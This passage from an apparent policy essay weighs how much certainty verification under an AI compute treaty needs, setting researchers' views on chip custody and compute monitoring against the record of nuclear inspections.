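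Panda also sees politics as the main obstacle and advises against designing verification around the worst case, but acknowledges that governments find worst cases harder to set aside when a technology could have greater consequences. The draft treaty is built around one such case. It requires near-certainty on the assumption that a single secret training run could be catastrophic.

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different agreements. A system that misses many chips can still be useful to an export-control agency. A warning agreement could probably still work if several thousand chips went missing for a few months. A ban on superintelligence would require custody, but custody alone would be far from enough. Daley's objection is stronger against monitoring what chips compute than against custody, since a list of chips reveals much less than a log of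 their computations.

Nuclear history partly supports starting with an imperfect system. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and that governments greatly strengthened inspections after Iraq came close to building a weapon despite the existing ones. But governments can learn this way only if the first failure is survivable, and supporters of a ban doubt that it would be.

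Whatever level of certainty the parties choose, they should agree on it early. In Daley's example, they agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one. For chips, the parties should decide before the first inspection how many chip-days count as a significant breach and how long a side has to explain a loss. At that point, neither side knows whose chips will be missing.
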